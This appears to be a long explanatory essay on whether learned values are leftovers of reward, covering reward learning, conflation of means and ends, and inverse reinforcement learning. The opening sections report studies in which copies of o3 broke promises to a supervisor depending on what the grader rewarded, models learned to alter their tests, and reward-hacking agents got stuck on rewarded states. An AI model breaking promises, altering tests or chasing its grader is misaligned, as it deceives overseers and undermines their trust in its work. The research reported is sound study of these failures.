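In a further test, this time of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could finish its task only by breaking the promise. Some copies had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leaders want honesty, and others had learned the reverse.

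| Copy of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

This is the same kind of test as telling the girl that the biscuits have run out. The late copy's promise-keeping depended mostly on what it believed the grader would reward. If it had kept its promises because it cared about the supervisor or about honesty, news about the grader should have made little difference. A second test, in which the model could finish its task only by falsifying reports, gave similar results.

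Højmark's team also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained by rewarding code that passed its tests. Both had learned to alter the tests. On one measure of programming style, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 points in one model and from 2 to 15 in the other. The documents never mentioned altering tests, so at least the first model seems to have learned something more general from the training than how to alter tests.

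The o3 results come from one training run and mostly from short programming tasks. Training on the documents may also have changed more than the intended beliefs. In the early copy, both sets of documents lowered promise-breaking well below its previous rate, perhaps because they made the model think more about honesty in general. A general effect like that can't easily explain why the late copies with opposite beliefs behaved so differently. The researchers also checked whether later copies had absorbed the documents better, but neither this nor the other explanations they checked accounted well for the rise.

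### How much of Turner's claim survives

These findings do not refute Turner's claim in its strict form. In the promise experiment, nobody saw a model tamper with its reward, and following what a grader wants is different from valuing a number in a computer's memory. Meinke, who supervised the study, says it makes no claim about how a model thinks of reward. The model might be thinking about what the grader wants, what will change its weights, or what number a memory location holds.

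But the findings weaken the picture that made the claim attractive. Turner's robot thinks about rubbish, not about what the trainer will reward. The late copy of o3 acted more as if it were working for the reward. When it believed the grader rewarded honesty, it kept its promise 91 per cent of the time, although this meant leaving its task unfinished and, according to the documents, going against OpenAI's leaders. In this one setting, it made roughly the choice that Turner used to define a reward optimizer.

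Turner now thinks reward optimizers are more likely than he did in 2022, partly because models already know about reward when reinforcement learning begins. He still predicts that ordinary training won't by itself produce a system that both chooses reward over completing its task more than 70 per cent of the time, across varied tasks, and tries to influence the reward signal itself. The promise experiment covers too few situations to meet the first condition and doesn't test the second.

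A model may also follow its grader in one setting and not in another. Højmark and his colleagues suggest that the same model might rely on habits that please users in ordinary conversation but think about graders when a programming task resembles its training. In a sample of OpenAI's recent internal programming traffic, Schoen and Nitishinskaya confirmed reasoning about graders or monitoring in only about 0.01 per cent of conversations. That figure includes only reasoning the models wrote down, but it is a reason not to treat the promise experiment as describing everything a model values.

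The experiment also does not show whether the late copy wants the grader's approval for its own sake or so that its trainers will leave some other goal alone. In the discussion of the toy environment, one reader argued that a model with such a plan would not give itself away by following an obvious hint. The reply was that o3 had not yet had any safety training, so it had little reason to hide. A model might also have learned that openly chasing reward rarely has consequences.

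### The same answers under a different instruction

What a model comes to value may not depend on its reward history alone. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) found in *Inoculation Prompting* that models that learn the same behaviour can end up with different values, depending on what they were asked to do. They trained copies of a small language model on programming answers that cheated by returning the result a visible test expected. For some copies, they added an instruction to every training problem asking for code that would work only on that test. They left the instruction out when evaluating the models.

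The copies trained with the instruction cheated less and solved more problems correctly than copies trained on the same answers without it. Irrelevant instructions, such as a request not to use a certain programming language, worked much worse. In another experiment, the researchers trained a model to agree with users who were always right. Telling the model during training that the user was correct usually made it less likely to agree with users who were wrong.

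People seem to learn in a similar way. If the girl's grandfather teaches her to bluff at cards and laughs with delight when she fools him, she probably won't become a liar, because she learns that bluffing is part of the game. If lying to her mother met with the same delight, she might learn something different.

The robot's rule suggests one reason. Suppose a model has a weight of 3 for the feature "the user asked me to cheat", and its other weights are 0. With the instruction present, z is 3 and the probability of cheating is already 0.95. A cheating answer then changes each active weight by only about 0.05, compared with 0.5 when the instruction is absent. Much as in blocking, the model learns little about itself because the instruction already predicts the cheating.

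In most of the settings that Wichers and his colleagues compared, instructions that produced more of the bad behaviour before training also did more to prevent it afterwards, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90. But this explanation can't be complete, because none of the instructions made the small programming model cheat before training, yet they still reduced its cheating afterwards. Small changes in wording also mattered a lot. In the experiment on agreement, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked far better than the same sentence beginning with "Respond".

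These experiments trained models to imitate written answers, without reward. The update is the same as the robot's with R fixed at 1, so the results are relevant, but a model that finds its own way to cheat might learn something else. The Anthropic paper of November 2025 is closer to this case because it concerns reinforcement learning. Højmark and his colleagues cite it among the evidence that such instructions partly prevent the wider misbehaviour that follows reward hacking.

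*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) taught models the framing earlier, in a separate stage before training them on risky advice. One such model still misbehaved at an average rate of 0.21 on similar questions, compared with 0.49 for a model without the extra stage. On less similar questions, the rates were 0.17 and 0.41.

Some of the habit may be hidden rather than removed. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common remedies can hide misbehaviour until something in the context triggers it. Models trained with these instructions can still misbehave under some system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives a model.

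Saying that a model acquired a behaviour because it led to reward leaves out much of what the model learned. Training on the same answer can teach a model to cheat whenever cheating is rewarded or to cheat when asked, depending on how the prompt frames the answer.

### Which trained values are leftovers

In the argument about human values, being formed by reward, being a means and being a leftover go together. Values in trained systems often have some of these properties without the others.

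| What the system does | Reward-directed? | Reward-formed? | Strict leftover? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple network keeps choosing the left lever | No | Yes | No, it was never a means |
| CoinRun network runs to the end of the level | No sign of it | Yes | No sign that it was ever a means |
| Network collects useless keys | No sign of it | Yes | Only if it once wanted keys in order to open chests |
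| Language model replies politely before any reward | No sign of it | No | No |
| Late copy of o3 keeps a promise | Largely | Unclear, since text may have taught it | No, it still depends on what the grader rewards |
| Late copy of o3 seeks the grader's approval | Yes, though perhaps for some further end | Probably, at least in part | Unknown |

The game-playing networks fit the description "reward-formed only". They pursue things that came before reward in training, even when reward no longer follows. Nobody has shown that this behaviour began as a means, so it may not be a leftover. It resembles one because it has outlasted its reward, but engineers had switched off the learning that might have corrected it.

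A strict leftover, like the interest Allport's student took in his subject, comes to depend less on the belief that once supported it. The clearest cases of values serving as a means are in language models, and they changed in the opposite direction. As o3 was trained for capabilities, keeping a promise came to depend more on beliefs about reward, so longer training with reward had made honesty more of a means.

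## What a system that learns human values should aim at

Developers often use reward learning, which means training an AI system on people's choices instead of writing down what people want. The system infers a reward function, a rule that gives each situation a number, and then acts to earn as much reward as it can. Anyone who thinks all human values are leftovers of innate reward has to decide whether such a system should serve those values or the innate reward they came from.

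### Four possible targets

Suppose the girl, now grown up, asks an AI assistant to plan her Sundays. Her grandfather is ill and lives an hour away by train. The assistant might aim at her innate reward function, the rule by which inborn circuits turn sweetness, warmth and perhaps approval into reward signals. It would then plan a visit to him only if no other way of spending the day produced more reward.

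The system might aim at the state values a person's brain has learned, which are estimates of future reward. Some of these estimates are high for things that only predict reward, such as the sound of a doorbell, and some are out of date.

A narrower target is her acquired incentives, the things she has learned to want for their own sake. Time with her grandfather would count, but the doorbell wouldn't. The assistant would also have to include what she has wanted from birth, such as relief from pain.

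Finally, the system might aim at what a person would endorse if she knew the relevant facts and had thought them through. The best-known version of this idea is reflective equilibrium, which the philosopher John Rawls described in 1971. A person reaches it by adjusting her principles and her judgements about particular cases until they fit together.

| Target | Her grandfather's company | The sound of his doorbell | Cigarettes she wishes she didn't crave | A wire to her reward circuits |
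|---|---|---|---|---|
| Innate reward | Only as a source of reward | No | If they produce enough reward | Yes |
| Learned state values | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, since her brain expects little from it |
| Acquired incentives | Yes | No | Probably | No |
| What she would endorse | Probably | No | No | Probably not |

### The dilemma

If all her values are leftovers, the assistant seems to face a dilemma. It could discard them on the grounds that they were only ever means to innate reward. It would then ignore her love for her grandfather, her honesty and her friendships, and serve only innate reward. The most efficient way to do that might be to stimulate her reward circuits directly.

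Or the system could treat every learned want as an end. It would then preserve wants that were only means, even after they could no longer achieve their ends. In Yudkowsky's supermarket example, it would keep giving the man his car keys after the earthquake had destroyed the chocolate he wanted.

Marklund and colleagues prove that a mistake like handing someone useless keys can produce the worst possible result, even when the mistake is slight.

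### Treating means as ends

Take Alice, who picked vegetables over ice cream. If she did so only for her health, an assistant that rewards itself for serving vegetables has taken a means for an end. The general error is to credit a situation with reward because the person expects good things to follow from it. Marklund and colleagues call this conflation, and define it by the equation

c × r̂(s) + k = (1 − β) × r(s) + β × V(s)

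Here r(s) is the true reward of situation s, r̂(s) is the reward the system infers, and V(s) is the state value of s for someone who acts as well as possible. Since the model has no final step, V counts only reward above the long-run average. The constants c (positive) and k only change the units and the zero point. The degree of conflation, β (beta), is above 0 and at most 1. When β is 1, the system treats state value as if it were reward.

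Their main example has three states, which we can picture as a woman's home, a mountain slope and the summit. She loves the view but hates the climb. Each day that she is at home and willing to go, there is a 1-in-100 chance that the weather lets her set out. A day on the slope has a reward of −1 for her, and a day at the summit has a reward of M, say 20. She then has to go home. Suppose her assistant has the right rewards except that it gives the slope 1 instead of −1, because it has noticed how eagerly she sets out.

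| State | True reward | Inferred reward | Next day if she moves on | Next day if she stays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home (the "common state") | 0 | 0 | Slope with probability 0.01, otherwise home | Home |
| Slope (the "instrumental goal") | −1 | 1 | Summit | Slope |
| Summit (the "terminal goal") | 20 | 20 | Home | Home |

If she always moves on, a full round takes 102 days on average, with 100 at home, one on the slope and one at the summit. The true reward for a round is −1 + 20 = 19, and the inferred reward is 1 + 20 = 21. If she stops on the slope, she gets the slope's reward every day.

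| Plan | True reward per day | Inferred reward per day |
|---|---|---|
| Always move on | 19/102, about 0.19 | 21/102, about 0.21 |
| Stay at home | 0 | 0 |
| Stay on the slope | −1 | 1 |

Staying on the slope is the worst possible plan, but the assistant calculates that it is almost five times as good as going to the summit.

The assistant's error is small by the definition. Being on the slope saves the woman an average of 100 days' waiting, each worth about 0.186, so the slope's state value is about 18.6 higher than home's. With β at 0.1, the slope's inferred reward would be 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 18.6 = 0.96, so an inferred reward of 1 corresponds to a conflation of about a tenth. With these numbers, the assistant goes wrong once β exceeds about 0.06.

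The first of the paper's three theorems generalizes this result. However slight the conflation, staying on the slope earns the most inferred reward if the summit is valuable enough and the chance of leaving home is low enough, even though the true reward for staying there is −1 a day.

The other two theorems concern how a system could make this error. In a common method, people compare two short clips of behaviour, and the system assumes that they prefer the clip containing more reward. But people also consider what is likely to happen after the clip ends. Suppose two one-step clips start at home, and one ends on the slope while the other ends at home. Nothing good has happened in either, but the woman prefers the one that ends on the slope because the summit comes next, and the system infers that she likes the slope.

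The second theorem is that if people choose in this way between one-step clips, and the comparisons link all the states, then with unlimited data the inferred reward equals the state value plus a constant, which is conflation with β = 1. The third theorem is that a system trained this way in the three-state example will choose the slope whenever M is greater than (1 + ε + ε²)/(1 − ε²), where ε (epsilon) is the chance of leaving home. With ε at 0.01, this threshold is about 1.01, so the summit's reward only has to be slightly larger than the penalty for climbing. With longer clips, which contain more of the real rewards, the system learns a mixture of reward and state value.

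### Stuck on the ladder

Something similar happened in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player has to use a ladder to get a key. Marklund and colleagues describe an agent, trained on a reward function learned from human feedback, that climbed to the top rung and stayed there. The agent could earn the reward for completing the level only once, because that ends the game, but it could collect the learned reward for the top rung indefinitely.

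*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) reports another case, with an agent meant to water all the tomatoes on a small grid. In many of the training comparisons, the preferred behavior visited more tomato squares than the alternative. After 1,800 comparisons, the system had learned to reward every step onto a tomato square, and the agent stayed on one instead of watering the rest.

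Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for people who wash their hands compulsively. A human therapist might ask a patient to wait one minute before washing, then gradually longer. A system that treats each short delay as an end in itself could keep asking for one-minute delays, because a cured patient would stop coming. Likewise, a system that is rewarded for steps towards shutting itself down might stay on to keep taking them.

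These last two cases are hypothetical, and the first theorem covers only the three-state example. Marklund and colleagues expect the danger to arise wherever people can seldom reach the best situations but can easily stay in unrewarding ones that usually lead to them. They also think that rewards learned in practice won't fit their equation exactly. But other kinds of error can do harm too. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) prove that a learned reward function can be accurate on average over its data and still produce very bad behaviour, because acting on it leads the system into situations that were rare in the data. They also prove that a low enough error limits the damage. The second horn of the dilemma is therefore a real problem, though nobody has measured how often it would harm people outside games.

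### Rewarding progress safely

Designers often reward progress because a learner rewarded only at the goal may take a very long time to find it. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) gives the example of a bicycle on a road. Each move gives a reward of −1, and reaching the end gives 100. A designer then adds 3 for every move forward, so a move forward gives 2 and a move back still gives −1. The bicycle now gains 1 each time it goes forward and back, so it gets more reward by doing this forever than by reaching the end. In a 1998 experiment, a simulated bicycle that was rewarded for heading towards its goal, but not penalized for heading away, circled its starting point.

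Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that avoids this. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and the learner gets the discounted change in potential whenever it moves from s to s′:

bonus = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

If each stretch of road raises the potential by 3 and γ is 1, a move forward gains 2 but a move back loses 4. Going forward and back loses 2 in total, the same as without the bonus. This kind of bonus never changes the best way to behave, whatever the potentials are. Ng and colleagues also prove that, unless the designer knows more about the environment, any other change to the rewards may alter the best way to behave, apart from rescaling them.

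In the mountain example, we can use state value as the potential and again set γ at 1. The woman's assistant gets a bonus of about 18.6 when she reaches the slope and 1.2 when she reaches the summit, and loses 19.8 when she goes home, so the bonuses cancel over each round. If she stays on the slope, her state value doesn't change, so the bonus is 0 and the day is correctly worth −1. The conflating assistant, by contrast, got its extra reward every day she was on the slope.

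Wiewiora shows in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with these bonuses makes the same updates as one that gets no bonuses but starts with the potentials added to its estimates of future reward. Such a bonus therefore works like an initial belief about where reward lies, not like an additional end. Dayan's model of sweetness, in which a pleasant taste is an early guess about nutrition, uses the same formula.

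An assistant could use this method to benefit from what people know about good means without turning those means into ends. But it would still have to know the true reward it was adding the bonus to.

### Why choices don't reveal ends

The same mathematics makes it hard to infer people's ends from their behaviour. Suppose one woman climbs a mountain only for the view, while another also gets a thrill from each step closer to the summit and an equal letdown from each step back. The thrill and letdown act as a potential-based bonus, so both women climb the same way, and nobody can tell them apart by watching.

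Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, described all the reward functions under which a given behaviour is optimal. There is always at least one, because a reward of 0 in every situation makes all behaviour equally good. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out what several kinds of data leave uncertain about the reward function. If people act by a known rule that makes worse actions less likely, even unlimited observation leaves potential-based bonuses undetermined.

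An assistant that wrongly believed in the second woman's thrill would often still give good advice, but the mistake matters when the world changes. Suppose someone builds a cable car. A woman who climbs only for the view will take it, while one who enjoys the climbing itself may not. An assistant that had only watched them climb couldn't predict this difference. Skalse and colleagues prove that with some kinds of data, the learned reward can be almost anything wherever the new environment works differently from the old one.

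The cable car can also provide the missing evidence. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites proofs that watching an expert in as few as two sufficiently different environments can be enough to identify the reward the expert is pursuing, and offers a method for choosing those environments. Telling the girl that the biscuits have run out applies the same idea.

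These proofs assume that the observer knows how well the person turns her wants into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person as a reward function together with a planner, their term for whatever converts rewards into behaviour, including biases and mistakes. Many different pairs of reward function and planner predict exactly the same behaviour in every environment. For example, a man who loses at chess may be a bad player who wants to win or a good player who wants to lose.

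| Alice's planner | Her reward function | What follows about the vegetables |
|---|---|---|
| Acts the same way whatever the rewards are | 0 for everything | She wants nothing |
| Always takes the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | Eating them is an end, like everything else she does |
| Always takes the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She hates eating them |
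| Plans ahead, with ordinary human biases | High for being healthy | Eating them is a means |

Scientists usually choose the simplest explanation in such cases. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would generate the planner and the reward function. By this measure, the first three rows are very simple, because a few lines of code can produce them from a record of Alice's behaviour. The last row needs a detailed account of human biases, such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Another problem is that reversing both the planner and the reward function in any pair gives an about equally simple pair in which Alice wants the opposite.

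Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the sensible explanation is more complex. They support this with informal arguments, and every measure of complexity depends somewhat on the programming language. But they don't need the conjecture to show that behaviour alone doesn't determine the reward function. Observers therefore also need assumptions about what people are likely to want and what counts as a mistake, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. People evidently share many of these, since they often agree about what someone else was trying to do.

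The second row is the extreme version of the policy of keeping every want as an end. A system that could already predict what Alice does could adopt this version without ever making a wrong prediction, so the evidence that it has misunderstood her must come from something other than her choices.

This is harder when the person is still learning how to get what she wants. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) finds that if the observer assumes only that she eventually does nearly as well as she could have done, it can learn which action she prefers in each situation, but in general nothing about how she ranks the others. *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025) concludes that researchers can recover the values behind a choice in fine detail from the choice itself, but it studies economic games, where the payoffs are explicit and there is little room to confuse a means with an end.

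### Methods that try to separate ends from means

Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, suggest that a system should learn two functions from people's choices, one for reward and one for what people expect to happen next. It scores a clip as

score = rewards in the clip + V(the state where the clip ends)

Here V represents the person's own expectations, which may be wrong. In a test, two simulated people both wanted a robot to reach the top right corner of a 5-by-5 grid. One wrongly believed the robot could pass through a wall and come out on the opposite side, and so thought the other corners were close to the goal. The two made different choices, but the system recovered the same reward function from both. It needed roughly 15,000 comparisons to reduce its typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

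The system learned faster when both clips ended in the same place, because the person's expectations then cancelled out. An assistant could similarly ask Alice whether she would prefer a month of vegetables or a month of ice cream if both left her equally healthy.

Other researchers think people judge a clip by its regret, meaning how far the behaviour falls short of the best available. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) applies this to chatbots and argues that people judge an unfinished answer by imagining how it will continue. Marklund and Van Roy object that a system can recover ends from regret only if the person's beliefs are correct. If she wrongly thinks the grid wraps round, a system that models the grid correctly will infer that she likes the left-hand edge. *SP3O* (2026) makes a similar objection and proposes a compromise between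 the regret model and the older one.

Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, propose a more direct approach, asking people why they want things. Someone helping to design a self-driving car might begin with "avoid traffic" and "avoid tolls". Asked why these matter, she says she wants a short, cheap journey. The designer repeats the question until the answers seem basic enough, then finds a measure for each, such as minutes and dollars. To learn how she weighs these against each other, the designer asks her to choose between imaginary journeys. Shi and Knox present the procedure and its mathematics but don't test it on people.

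Asking "why?" works well for traffic, but it is less clear where the answers should stop for a person. If someone asks the young woman why she visits her grandfather, she may say that she loves him and have nothing to add. The procedure would then record his company as an end, although reward taught her to want it. If she says that seeing him makes her happy, the questioner has to work out whether happiness is her reason for visiting or only a result.

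The two-function method looks more promising for finding hidden means because it doesn't depend on people understanding their own motives. But Marklund and Van Roy tested it on simulated people who chose exactly according to its model. Like the other methods, it assumes that the person has a definite reward function.

### The "true reward" of someone whose ends are all learned

Marklund and colleagues don't discuss where a person's true reward, r, comes from, and their theorems don't depend on it. If a person learned all her ends from innate reward, we can define r in two ways, which lead to opposite conclusions.

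If r is the young woman's innate reward, time with her grandfather has value only for the warmth and approval it leads to, and an assistant that treats it as an end commits conflation. But if r is what she now wants for its own sake, time with him belongs in r, and the assistant would be wrong to leave it out or replace it with an easier source of warmth. The definition of conflation takes r as given, so it can't be used to choose between these two readings of r.

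*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) questions whether people have such a reward function r at all. It argues that knowledge and values evolved together to support survival and growth, so a living thing's intelligence is never separate from its values. If so, dividing a person into a reward function and a set of beliefs is only an approximation. The approximation still works for Alice, who would give up vegetables if she heard that they do nothing for her health.

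The word "leftover" may seem to settle which r is right, but each of its senses supports a different conclusion about the visits.

| If her wish to visit him is… | Then her true reward… | And the assistant should… |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-directed | Is the pleasure she expects | Look for other ways to provide it |
| Reward-formed | Could be either, since origin doesn't settle it | Find out whether she would go without expecting pleasure |
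| Reward-sustained | May include his company, but only while the reward lasts | Take care not to remove the reward without asking her |
| Reward-outlasting | Includes his company, unless she is acting on an outdated estimate | Check that she is still glad she went |
| A strict leftover | Includes the visits, since she no longer makes them for something else | Support them unless she disowns the wish |

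The dilemma depends on treating a love that was formed by reward as if it were aimed at reward. An assistant can accept that reward formed all of a person's values and still treat many of them as ends. It can also treat her train ticket as a means, because she would stop wanting it if she learned that the line had closed. The assistant needs to know whether she wants something now because of what she believes it will lead to.

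If her love is reward-sustained, a further problem is that the assistant could change what she wants. It might make her visits dull and her Sundays at home delightful, and after a few years she might no longer want to go. It would then satisfy her wants perfectly, but only after making them easier to satisfy. So the assistant needs a rule about which changes to her values it may cause, and her present true reward doesn't determine that rule.

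### The case for innate reward

There are serious arguments for aiming at innate reward, even though the wire makes it look like an absurd target. One is that learned wants are often mistaken. An assistant that served only present wants would buy Homer the Milky Way bar that he will find too sweet, and would never tell Marge about the frog legs she would love. An assistant that also considered what their innate circuits respond to could do better, and both of them might be grateful.

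Learned wants also depend on who did the teaching. A company can train its customers to crave its product, and a cruel father can teach his son to enjoy humiliating people. An assistant that treats every learned want as an end in itself will protect whatever wants other people have instilled. Innate reward offers a standard for judging those wants that neither the company nor the father designed.

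Innate reward may also be easier to discover. Armstrong and Mindermann's result concerns what an observer can infer from behaviour, but neuroscientists can examine the reward circuits themselves. If Byrnes is right that evolution fixed the rules these circuits follow, people's innate rewards are much more alike than their opinions about how to live.

A person's wants tend to follow her rewards. Most of what rats learn to want seems to fade once reward stops for long enough. If people are similar, a person's current wants may be temporary, which is a reason for an assistant to serve the innate reward that will shape her later wants instead.

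### The case against it

The main objection to aiming at innate reward is that innate circuits respond to signs of good things, so a system can trigger them without providing the things themselves. The circuits for sweetness respond to sweeteners that contain no nutrients. If people have a circuit for approval, a machine that flatters them all day may set it off as well as a friend does. A defender can rule out direct stimulation of the reward circuits by making the target real food and real friends instead of the signal, but then the target is no longer the innate reward function. To say that the flattery doesn't count, the defender has to appeal to what people care about, and most of that is learned.

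Innate rewards are also means to something else. Marklund and colleagues note that evolutionary biologists explain the desires for food and play as hard-wired wants that only indirectly help an animal spread its genes. If an assistant discards friendship because people came to value it as a means to innate reward, it should discard the pleasure of sweetness for the same reason, and it would end up serving genetic fitness, which hardly anyone wants. An assistant that stops at innate reward therefore needs a reason other than the fact that learned values came from it.

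Reward is not the same as pleasure, since a drug user can crave a drug she no longer enjoys. A system that maximized innate reward might therefore leave people with strong cravings for things they hardly enjoy. If innate reward matters because it feels good, the system should aim at pleasure instead, and the argument from reinforcement learning gives no special support for that aim.

People come to want what rewards them, but this doesn't show that giving them those rewards serves their interests. Someone who takes heroin every day for a month, for example, will probably want it afterwards. The mother in Allport's example loves a son who brings her mostly grief. A system that aimed at her innate rewards might distract her until she stopped caring about him, and she would regard that as a terrible loss.

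The objections are stronger if innate reward is the only target. But the examples of Homer and Marge show that an assistant should pay attention to it. Innate reward can help predict which wants will disappoint a person and what she might come to love. It would then serve as evidence about her values, as in Wentworth and Lorell's account.

### What people would endorse

Reflection can handle the cases where the other targets fail. The young woman can decide that she would rather not crave cigarettes, that her beach holidays are a waste of money and that she wants to keep visiting her grandfather. She can also object to a plan to change her wants before anyone carries it out.

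But reflection may not have a single outcome. Armstrong and Mindermann describe reflective equilibrium and similar proposals as underdefined and disputed. They cite studies in which the order of the questions changed people's judgements about their own values, and in which hearing an argument changed people's minds about what was rational. People also reflect using values they have already learned, so the cruel father's son might think carefully and conclude that the weak deserve what they get.

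An assistant doesn't have to settle all this in advance, because it can ask. Van Roy's lecture notes *Reward Learning* (2025) retell the story of King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold. A genie that knew it was uncertain about his wishes could have asked whether he meant his food as well. Before booking the train, an assistant could likewise ask the young woman whether she would want to go even if her grandfather slept through the whole visit.
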